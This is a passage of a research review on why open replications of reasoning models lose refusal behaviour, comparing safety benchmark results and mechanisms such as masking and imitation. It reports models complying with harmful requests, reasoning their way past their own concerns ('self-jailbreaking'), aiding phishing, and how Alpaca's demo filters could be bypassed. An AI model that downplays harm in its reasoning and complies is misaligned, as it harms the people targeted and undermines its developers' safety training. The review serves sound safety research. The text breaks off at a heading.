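The replication and its original scored level on JailbreakBench and AdvBench, and the replication did better on XSTest. Together with the borderline result on HarmBench, these scores suggest that the first version, OpenThinker-7B, reproduced its original's safety about as closely as the tests could measure. That isn't much of an achievement, because the original complied with so many harmful requests. OpenThinker-7B was also far behind the original on mathematics, which makes it an odd kind of replication. The two later versions, which overtook the original on mathematics, are the ones with a clear safety gap. Li and colleagues didn't test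 them, so the evidence for that gap comes from a single judge and a single set of prompts.

DeepSeek's 14B model gave about half as many harmful answers on JailbreakBench as its 7B model, so generalising from 7B replications to 32B ones may overstate how many harmful answers the larger models give.

### Sky-T1 and its teacher

The result differs when the original is a safer model. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed twelve reasoning models, including the open replication Sky-T1 and QwQ, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both have 32 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. According to Guha and colleagues, NovaSky built Sky-T1's reasoning data by distilling a QwQ model. The two are therefore teacher and student with the same starting model, unlike the pair in the OpenThinker comparison.

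To choose a judge for long reasoning traces, Jiang and colleagues labelled 272 answers by hand and compared four automatic methods with these labels. Llama Guard matched the labels 88.2% of the time, HarmBench's judge 80.9% and a search for stock refusal phrases 70.2%. They then used Llama Guard to judge the models' responses to 310 plain requests from StrongREJECT and 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks that language models wrote using tactics from real conversations. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for seven of the twelve models.

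| Model | Starting model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 97.1 | 64.0 |
| Sky-T1-32B-Flash | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| R1 distilled, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 |
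| Skywork-o1 (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.1 | 53.6 |

Sky-T1's rate of safe responses to plain requests was 45.7 points lower than QwQ's, far more than sampling error could produce. The gap was wider in a smaller run, where each model answered each of 60 requests five times. QwQ gave five safe answers to 93.3% of the requests, while Sky-T1 did so for 33.3%. Someone who can keep asking will therefore get an unsafe answer from Sky-T1 to most harmful questions, but will rarely get one from QwQ.

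Sky-T1 copied the reasoning of QwQ's preview release, which refused almost every harmful request, but it didn't acquire that behaviour. This isn't evidence against QwQ's own safety training, which NovaSky never ran. QwQ's near-perfect score may also be specific to the preview release or to StrongREJECT. Li and colleagues found that the later QwQ-32B gave harmful answers to 23% of JailbreakBench requests, only slightly better than the 27% for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model.

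Sky-T1 gave safe responses to 51.4% of plain requests, about the same as the 50.5% for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. Whether Sky-T1 counts as a safety success or a failure therefore depends on which model is treated as the original, and the same is true of every replication of R1. R1 gave safe responses to 84.7% of plain requests, while the distilled models that carry its name did so for between 19.2% and 55.3%. A replication can match a distilled model and still be much less safe than R1.

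The jailbreak column needs more caution. The smaller DeepSeek models did better on jailbreaks than on plain requests, but the jailbreaks can't have made them more careful. A weak model may fail to follow an elaborate prompt and write something harmless, which the judge counts as safe.

### Before and after DeepSeek's own distillation

DeepSeek's six distilled models are themselves useful evidence because many people have tested them and the outside groups copied the same procedure. But only the 70B model, which started from the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from Meta, allows a before-and-after test of a chat model's refusals. Jiang and colleagues list the other five as starting from base models, so comparing one of them with the chat model of the same family shows how two related models differ, not how one model changed.

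Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the 70B pair, along with R1, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. They used AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that company policies or government regulations forbid, and three cybersecurity tests. These consist of requests for help with cyberattacks (377 prompts), requests to misuse a code interpreter (500), and a task in which the model tries to trick a simulated victim over several messages (200). GPT-4o judged the responses. The first four columns give the percentage of responses that were safe, and the last gives the percentage of XSTest's safe questions that the model refused fully or in part.

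| Model | AIR-Bench | Cyberattack help | Code interpreter | Phishing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| R1 distilled, 70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 7.2 |

The distilled model was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests. The drop on AIR-Bench is small but, with so many prompts, well beyond chance. The 27-point drop on the code interpreter test is large and clearly not due to chance, while the 4.8-point drop on cyberattack help could be noise. Some results within the averages went the other way. On hate and toxicity, one of AIR-Bench's 16 categories, the distilled model was 11 points safer than Llama 3.3.

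Jiang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about these two models by a different method. They collected 350 pairs of answers that their safety classifier had flagged and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was safer. Llama 3.3 won 45.7% of the pairs and the distilled model 32.3%. The distilled model was safer in 76.6% of cases when compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the base model from which Meta had made Llama 3.3. So DeepSeek's training removed some of Meta's safety training but left much of it in place.

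The distilled 70B model, also a copy of R1, was neither clearly safer nor clearly less safe than R1 in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It did better on cyberattack help but worse on AIR-Bench and the code interpreter, and it was almost 30 points behind R1 on StrongREJECT. The answer to whether distillation preserves safety depends heavily on which harmful requests a tester picks.

Zhou and colleagues measured how useful the unsafe answers were, as well as counting refusals. For AIR-Bench they took questions to which both a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart had given unsafe answers, and scored the answers with two reward models trained to rate helpfulness. The reasoning models scored higher. In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 graded persuasion, rapport and argument on a scale from 0 to 5. The distilled 70B model averaged 1.96 against 1.61 for Llama 3.3, and R1 averaged 2.89 against 2.17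 for V3. None of these models refused to phish more than 4% of the time, so refusal rates would barely distinguish them, even though R1 was plainly better at phishing than V3. A replication with higher reasoning scores can therefore do more harm even if it refuses as often as its original.

### The same models in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) from the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six distilled models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark. They recorded how often each model refused risky questions and how often its answers contained harmful content. They compared each distilled model with what they took to be its starting model.

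| Distilled model | Comparison model | Refused, comparison → distilled | Harmful, comparison → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 58.96% → 58.96% | 15.77% → 7.13% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 64.15% → 60.48% | 7.13% → 3.02% |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.69% → 59.40% | 3.67% → 3.02% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.93% → 59.40% | 0.00% → 1.30% |
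| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.71% → 62.85% | 0.00% → 0.86% |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.48% → 55.08% | 6.91% → 3.46% |

The distilled models refused less often in four pairs out of six, and on average the refusal rate fell from 60.65% to 59.36%. The share of harmful answers also fell in four pairs, from 5.58% to 3.13% on average. Both rates could fall because about a third of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful. For example, a model can discuss a loaded question about ethnic groups without saying anything hateful. Whether distillation appears to have made these models better or worse therefore depends on which of the two rates is reported.

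The team also scored whether the models gave responsible guidance. The average fell more steeply on this measure, from 55.58% to 50.65%, and the 7B and 14B models each scored about 13 points below their comparison models. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, accuracy fell by about two points on average, and every distilled model did worse on discrimination.

Most of these pairs don't measure a change, because Jiang and colleagues' list shows that DeepSeek didn't start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or the other Qwen chat models. Only the 70B pair compares a model before and after distillation. Against the trend, that model refused slightly more often after distillation and gave half as many harmful answers. The percentages fit a test of 463 questions, so the extra refusals come to only 12 answers and could be chance. The fall in harmful answers, from 32 to 16, is less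 likely to be chance.

Two separate studies found that these same two models became less safe in English. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and learned from the Chinese portion of DeepSeek's training samples. If so, the same fine-tuning can weaken refusal in a language where the starting model had good safety training and improve it where that training was limited. Their benchmark also focuses mostly on discrimination and violations of official values, which are very different from the cyberattacks in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so the subject may matter as much as the language.

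### R1 against DeepSeek-V3

Whether R1 appears safer than DeepSeek-V3 depends on the test. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was less safe than V3. Zhou and colleagues found R1 almost 13 points safer on AIR-Bench, which covers a broad range of requests, but less safe in tests of cyberattack help and the code interpreter.

Copyright requests, which DeepSeek blamed for R1's weakness on HarmBench, explain at most part of it. On 200 HarmBench requests that didn't involve copyright, R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% and V3 to 18.0%, as judged by Llama Guard. Half of the difference comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful answers to 46.4% and V3 to 3.6%. Most of the rest comes from illegal activity, cybercrime and misinformation. The two models were level on harassment.

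DeepSeek didn't train R1 from V3, so these figures can't show that reasoning training removed safety. They do describe the model that replications try to reproduce. Even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model, did better, giving harmful answers to 13.5% of the same requests.

### Newer models and gaps in the evidence

The models above date mostly from 2025, and small open models have since become much better at reasoning. VibeThinker-3B, from the Chinese social media company Weibo, scored 94.3 on AIME 2026 according to its developers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared it with Qwen2.5-3B, which they give as its starting model. They sampled eight answers to each of 200 harmful prompts and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge them. VibeThinker's final answers were unsafe 16.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for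 Qwen's.

That is a far smaller loss than the 22 to 41 points in the OpenThinker models. Latif and colleagues don't give an error range for this pair. Their ranges for pairs of VibeThinker variants extend about two points either way and would be wider for two less similar models, so the gap is probably real. VibeThinker is another example of outsiders adding reasoning to an existing open model rather than a replication of R1, but it shows that adding reasoning doesn't always cause a large loss of refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a marked increase in compliance after mathematics training in s1.1-7B, a model in the *s1* line of replications.

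Any test of a reasoning model could understate how often it is unsafe if unfinished answers count as safe. VibeThinker's results in a larger audit by Latif and colleagues, which used 1,200 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, show the problem. The model reached a final answer only 63.8% of the time, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the unfinished ones as safe would lower the figure to 11.7%, but a model that reaches its output limit while still reasoning hasn't refused anything. Few of the earlier comparisons can rule out this problem, which would make a replication that reasons at length look safer than it is.

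Reasoning itself may also make models comply more. Users can switch the reasoning trace of Qwen3 models on or off without changing the weights. When Latif and colleagues switched it on, the rate of unsafe final answers rose by between 1.7 and 9.1 points at all four sizes they tested, though the 1.7-point rise at 8B narrowly missed statistical significance. So when a replication that reasons does worse than a starting model that doesn't, the reasoning itself may account for some of the gap. If Qwen3 is representative, it would account for only a small part at the size of the OpenThinkers.

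The biggest weakness of this evidence is its coverage, since OpenThinker and Sky-T1 are the only well-known R1-era replications with figures that can be compared with an original's. There are no such figures for Open-R1's 7B model, or for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The nearest substitute is a group of experimental Olmo 3 models that the Allen Institute trained in the same way, without supervised fine-tuning. Latif and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 35.1% for the version trained on mathematics. On AILuminate, the base model did slightly better, with 35.4% unsafe answers compared with 39.2% for the mathematics version. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone seems to leave a base model about as unsafe as it was. The main Olmo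 3 reasoning model, whose training included safety data, gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

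## Experiments on why reasoning training weakens refusal

Comparing finished models can't show which part of the training made OpenThinker comply more often than its starting model, but a controlled experiment gets closer. Researchers take a chat model with safety training, record how often it fulfils a set of harmful requests, train it on harmless reasoning data, and repeat the test with the same requests and judge. If compliance rises by more than chance would explain, the reasoning training caused it. Repeating the experiment with other starting models and datasets shows how general the effect is. The main experiments of this kind use SFT, so they apply more directly to distilled replications such as OpenThinker and *s1* than to projects such as DAPO, which rebuilt DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

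### Harmless data and refusal before reasoning models

Researchers knew before R1 that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 requests prohibited by the two companies' usage policies and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on Dolly weakened refusal somewhat less. For Llama 2, larger updates or smaller batches generally weakened it more.

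Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training a model to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse. They also tried adding examples of refusals to Alpaca. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%, four times the rate before fine-tuning.

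Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,600 examples for each. Alpaca, Dolly and a set of programming instructions usually weakened refusal, but medical exam questions did not. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short worked solutions, weakened refusal only in OLMo-2-13B, where it raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

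*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K. This conflicts with Cao and colleagues' experiments, in which the same Llama model fulfilled only 0.3% of harmful requests after GSM8K training. Different training settings may explain the conflict, given how much they mattered for Llama 2. Whatever the explanation, training on mathematics data can leave refusal intact, but replications of R1 train on long reasoning traces rather than GSM8K.

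### Training Qwen2.5 on reasoning traces

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled experiment with such traces in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They define reasoning-induced misalignment as safety getting worse after harmless reasoning training while reasoning scores hold steady or improve. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the first 10,000 examples of the distilled AM dataset. Every example includes a reasoning trace, and outputs average about 2,400 tokens. A keyword search for harmful content flagged 146 examples, nearly all because a science question mentioned ricin.

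The test was HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini scored only the final answer, from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as compliance. To see how general the effect was, the team also trained a 14B Qwen model twice with different settings, two models from other families on AM, and the 3B model on MetaMathQA, whose step-by-step solutions have no separate trace. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training.

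| Starting model | Training data | Harmful-compliance rate (%) | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AM | 10.0 → 20.3 | 29.7 → 28.6 | 4.2 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AM | 13.3 → 25.3 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 10.4 → 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run 1 | AM | 7.0 → 6.3 | 38.4 → 46.7 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run 2 | AM | 7.0 → 4.7 | 38.4 → 44.2 | 13.3 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MetaMathQA | 10.0 → 12.7 | 29.7 → 24.8 | 4.2 → 0.4 |
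| Gemma 3 4B | AM | 12.7 → 5.0 | 28.8 → 28.8 | 11.7 → 6.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | AM | 34.0 → 30.7 | 41.5 → 19.0 | 26.3 → 2.9 |

The rises in the first two rows are each more than three standard errors, and when the team reran the judge on three of the trained models, their rates moved by at most 1.3 points. So harmless reasoning data can weaken refusal by itself. OpenThinker-7B started from the same 7B model, and less than a tenth of OpenThinker's data was enough to raise that model's compliance by 12 points.

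But only two of the seven runs showed the effect. Compliance fell in four of the others, and the rise after training on MetaMathQA could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning-induced misalignment as conditional. The runs in other model families aren't directly comparable, because they used about 24,000 examples instead of 10,000 and the Ministral model lost most of its reasoning ability.

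The table also weakens the case for a trade-off between reasoning and safety, which is how Guha and colleagues interpreted the OpenThinker scores. The 3B and 7B models became less safe with hardly any improvement in reasoning. The 14B model improved by 6 to 8 points on GPQA and became, if anything, safer.

A better clue is how often the models wrote a reasoning trace. The starting models never wrote one. After training, the 3B model wrote a trace in 46% of its answers to harmful requests, the 7B model in 60%, and the 14B model in one of 300. In the two smaller models, about 40% of the answers with a trace were harmful, compared with 1.9% (3B) and 4.2% (7B) of those without. This gap overstates the effect of reasoning, because the models may have started a trace mostly on requests they would have answered anyway. When Latif and colleagues switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off for the same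 requests, the gap was under 10 percentage points.

Of the traces that came with harmful answers, 67% contained safety or ethical concerns, and over 90% presented the answer as help for the user. *Self-Jailbreaking* describes the same behaviour in other models after harmless reasoning training. With no jailbreak in the prompt, these models play down the harm in their reasoning and then comply.

### The safety-direction penalty

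Zhu and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss during training. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents it as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For 520 harmful requests, the team recorded the hidden states of the starting model when the request was followed by a refusal and when it was followed by the start of a compliant answer. The average difference at a layer is that layer's safety direction, Ŝ. The team measured how far training had moved the model along it:

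d = (hidden state after training − hidden state before training) · Ŝ.

A negative d means a shift towards compliance. The safety-direction penalty adds the square of this shift to the ordinary training loss, averaged over a chosen set of layers M:

loss = SFT loss + γ × (1/|M|) Σ d².

The training data stays the same, with no refusals added. With γ = 0.5, the harmful-compliance rate after training was 10.0% for the 3B model and 11.3% for the 7B model, about the same as before any reasoning training. GPQA scores were 2 to 4 points below those of the starting models.

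The repair worked less well than these figures suggest. The penalty made the 7B model safer mainly by making it reason less. The model wrote a trace in only 18% of its answers to harmful requests, down from 60%, and 42% of the answers with a trace were still harmful. The 3B model wrote a trace every time, but 181 of its 300 answers were repetitive loops, and 56 of these counted as refusals even though they included some harmful material before the text was cut off. The 3B results also vary unevenly with γ, from 10.3% at 0.05 to 18.0% at 0.1 and back to 10.0% at 0.5, so the good result may be partly luck.

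The measured shifts support the team's explanation better at 7B than at 3B. In the layers the team focused on, the 7B model shifted consistently towards compliance. The 3B model's layers shifted in both directions and the shifts almost cancelled out, although its compliance rate had doubled.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

If reasoning training makes a model forget what it learned about harm, its hidden states should no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states. Zhu and colleagues found that a probe for harmful requests was about 98% accurate both before and after reasoning training. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, beat always guessing "refuse" before training but not afterwards. This second result is weaker than it sounds because the 3B starting model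 complied with only about 26 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" was already right 91% of the time.

Cao and colleagues ran a stricter test on their much larger set of models. They trained each probe on the original chat model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, so it would work only if the information kept its original form. A newly trained probe could have succeeded even if that form had changed.

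They read the hidden states at two points. At the last token of the request, the probe kept between 97% and 113% of its original separation in all 138 models, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, it kept a median of 38% in models whose refusal had weakened and 87% in the others. The less separation a model kept at this second point, the more its compliance had risen (rank correlation −0.87). On requests from datasets the probe had not seen, it kept less of its separation at the first point, 84% in the models with weakened refusal.

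So these models still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction has less influence on how their answers start. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side route that turns recognition of harm into refusal. The paper uses this to explain why safety breaks easily and why it is easy to restore.

Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the extra compliance, and their main models don't reason before answering. They also fine-tuned a reasoning model, DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, and found that the separation at the end of the request remained there too. But fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data almost stopped that model from reasoning, so its compliance rates before and after fine-tuning aren't comparable.

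*Self-Jailbreaking* found that models can reduce the perceived harmfulness of a request while they reason. This is compatible with the probe results, because the probes read the hidden states before the reasoning trace begins. A model could correctly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at that point and lose the distinction over the next thousand tokens.

### Masked safety and light retraining

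Li and colleagues argue that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms rather than erasing them. They tested this on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B models. Adding reminders, examples or other safety text to the prompt cut the Qwen model's harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 45% to between 23% and 34%, but also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 11 points. They then removed the neurons that mattered most for reasoning problems but not for a set of safety examples. This clearly reduced harmful answers in both models, while removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference.

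Their repair method, SafeReAct, uses the model without its reasoning neurons as a guide. It trains a small add-on so that the full model's hidden states on harmful requests resemble the guide's, while those on reasoning problems stay the same. This takes 300 training steps on one graphics processor. For comparison, Li and colleagues retrained the models on some ordinary reasoning data and SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues' set of about 50,000 safety examples with reasoning traces.

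| Model | Harmful answers on JailbreakBench: original / SafeReAct / SafeChain | GSM8K accuracy: original / SafeReAct / SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% / 0% / 9% | 93% / 91% / 79% |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 45% / 1% / 8% | 92% / 91% / 71% |
| R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 33% / 0% / 27% | 88% / 87% / 63% |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | 23% / 0% / 7% | 94% / 94% / 81% |

SafeReAct reduced harmful answers to nearly zero in all four models and lowered accuracy on GSM8K by at most 2 points. Li and colleagues say SafeChain lowers accuracy by approximately 20%, but in their results the average loss is 18 points on GSM8K and 12 on MATH-500. This is a large example of what researchers call the safety tax. SafeReAct raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions by at most 2 points, so it didn't simply make the models refuse everything.

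The near-zero rates probably overstate the improvement, because the team used JailbreakBench results to choose how many neurons to remove and used AdvBench, its other main test, to build the safety examples. XSTest's unsafe questions are a fairer test, and on those OpenThinker-7B's harmful answers fell from 19% to 4%.

The larger problem is that the repair's success can't show that a model's original safety training survived. Of the four models, only OpenThinker-7B started from a chat model with safety training. The repair worked just as well on the other three, which had no such training for reasoning to mask. The results better support the more modest conclusion that these models already represent harmfulness well enough for a little training to connect it to refusal. Cao and colleagues cite earlier findings that even base models separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

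The effect extends beyond reasoning models. SafeReAct cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one.

### Refusals that depend on the first sentence

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying in its first words, but a reasoning model can work towards either in its reasoning trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examines when the outcome becomes fixed. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers had four open-weight models write five traces, and then five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace agreed much more than answers from different traces, so the trace affects whether the model refuses.

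The researchers then took prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the trace and restarted the model from successive points in it. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model, the first sentence often decided the result. For a request about identity theft, all 15 continuations scored zero for compliance on StrongREJECT when the model began by noting that someone was asking the question. The continuations averaged 0.98 out of 1 when it began with a very similar sentence that treated the request as a problem for it to work out.

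The same sentences had a similar effect on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model. The researchers suggest that both student models learned these associations from R1, though they didn't test R1. Two of the three harmful traces that Zhu and colleagues print also open by treating the request as a problem to solve, as traces for mathematics problems normally do. A student trained mostly on such problems would have seen that opening thousands of times.

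In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the outcome instead became settled gradually over the trace. OpenAI had trained it with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers and then rewards it for doing so well. The researchers suggest that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without its function. That is plausible, but GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice the size of the Llama model, and the sentence-by-sentence comparison covers only 32 selected prompts per model.

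### Distilling a teacher's refusals

If a student model never sees refusals, an obvious remedy is to add some from a safer teacher to its training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected its responses to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them, without reasoning traces. They then tested the models on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts.

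| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the responses made Gemma and Qwen less safe, and the results held up when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. Llama's small rise was not statistically significant.

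Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes: forgetting, amplification of the teacher's weaknesses, and the content of the responses. The last has the most direct evidence. A judge model classed only 57% of the responses as simple refusals. Another 33% were "boundary" cases, in which o1-mini gave a careful, partly helpful answer on a sensitive subject. A student could learn from these to engage with such requests without learning o1-mini's limits. When the team kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. The team didn't run a control of the same size, so part of the improvement may come from training on less data.

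Even then, Gemma gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before any training, though every training example was a refusal. GSM8K accuracy also fell by 4 to 9 points in all three models, with either version of the data.

### Four explanations compared

These experiments bear on four explanations of why reasoning training weakens refusal. They can overlap, but they make different predictions.

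| Explanation | Prediction | Results in favour | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting: training erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests | Probes for harmful requests stop working | None from the probes | Probes still worked in the models of Cao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues |
| Masking: reasoning suppresses refusal behaviour that is still there | Harmful answers occur mainly with a trace, and light retraining restores refusal | The gap between answers with and without a trace; SafeReAct | SafeReAct works equally well on models that started without safety training |
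| Imitation: the student copies a weakly trained teacher | Students refuse about as often as their teacher, and in similar ways | The same opening sentences sway two students of R1 | Sky-T1 complied far more often than its teacher, QwQ |
| Missing refusals: the new data never shows the model refusing | Any harmless data weakens refusal, and adding refusals prevents it | Adding safety data helped in Qi and colleagues' tests and in *Self-Jailbreaking* | Qwen2.5-14B and most models trained on GSM8K kept refusing |

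Forgetting, in the sense of losing the distinction itself, is the easiest explanation to reject for ordinary fine-tuning. For long reasoning traces, the evidence against it comes from only two models. A model could still forget in a narrower sense, by keeping the distinction but losing the learned link from it to refusal.

That narrower version is hard to tell apart from masking. If reasoning only masks refusal, a retrained model should refuse as often as it did before retraining whenever it answers without a reasoning trace. In Zhu and colleagues' data, answers without a trace were indeed rarely harmful, but the model itself determined which requests got a trace. Nobody has yet made retrained Qwen2.5 models answer every request both with and without a trace. Li and colleagues' neuron-removal test doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because they ran it only on models that started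 from base models.

Imitation of the teacher explains the style of the students' reasoning traces better than it explains how often they refuse. Sky-T1 and R1's distilled students were all less safe than their teachers on plain requests. Training on a teacher's answers to mathematics problems can hardly pass on its willingness to refuse, though it can pass on the way the teacher begins a trace. In the distilled Llama model, how a trace began often determined the outcome.

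Missing refusals can't be the whole cause, because the same refusal-free data that made Qwen2.5-7B less safe did not do the same to the 14B model. But without refusals, nothing in the training counteracts a drift towards compliance once it starts. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a small amount of safety reasoning data counteracted this drift without loss of reasoning ability. The choice of examples matters, however, because in the o1-mini experiment a set in which a third of the responses were partly helpful did more harm than good.

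## Chat and fully open recipes that left safety out, and those that included it

Groups copying chat models had to decide whether to include refusals in their training data almost two years before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Two of the best-known early projects left safety training out. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later included safety training in a fully open chat recipe and measured the effect of the safety data.

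### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* (March 2023) how cheaply outsiders could copy a chat model. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and answers, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. The data cost less than $500, and the three-hour training run cost less than $100.

Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error means Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails, so the comparison didn't test whether the models refuse harmful requests.

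The group reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than the original, produced toxic text and stereotypes, and wrote polished misinformation. The group allowed only academic use because of LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms of use, and because it had not designed adequate safety measures.

Alpaca's public demo used OpenAI's moderation service to filter harmful content and a watermark to make the model's outputs detectable. These safeguards were built around the model rather than trained into it, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could get round them by training their own copy. The group later closed the demo because it had mostly served its purpose, hosting cost money and the content filters were inadequate, they explained. The recipe and data stayed public, so people could still build an unfiltered version.

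Taori and colleagues had considered this risk before the release. They accepted that publishing the recipe would show bad actors what was feasible, but hoped it would also prompt academics to work on defences. They argued that once the recipe was out, releasing the data, weights and code added little further risk.

### What imitation transferred

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much of a chat model this kind of copying reproduces (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. Their largest source was about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on a sharing website.

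Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copies used lists and a confident tone about as often as ChatGPT did, but they had not picked up its knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Training the same model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling the test raised its score to 27.

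Some of ChatGPT's safety behaviour transferred too. Gudibande and colleagues gave the models RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model to write offensive text, and scored the output with an automatic toxicity rater. The copies were less toxic than the original LLaMA models, which the group explained by saying that the copies had learned to decline much as ChatGPT does. The group concluded that a developer with a strong base model could use imitation to avoid paying for its own fine-tuning data.

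The reasoning replications of 2025 show the opposite pattern, possibly because their training data differs. Unlike solutions to mathematics problems, conversations posted by ordinary users probably include some refusals by ChatGPT. The Berkeley evidence on safety is limited, however, because it covers toxicity rather than harmful compliance, and a polite, accurate guide to making a weapon would count as non-toxic.

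### Zephyr

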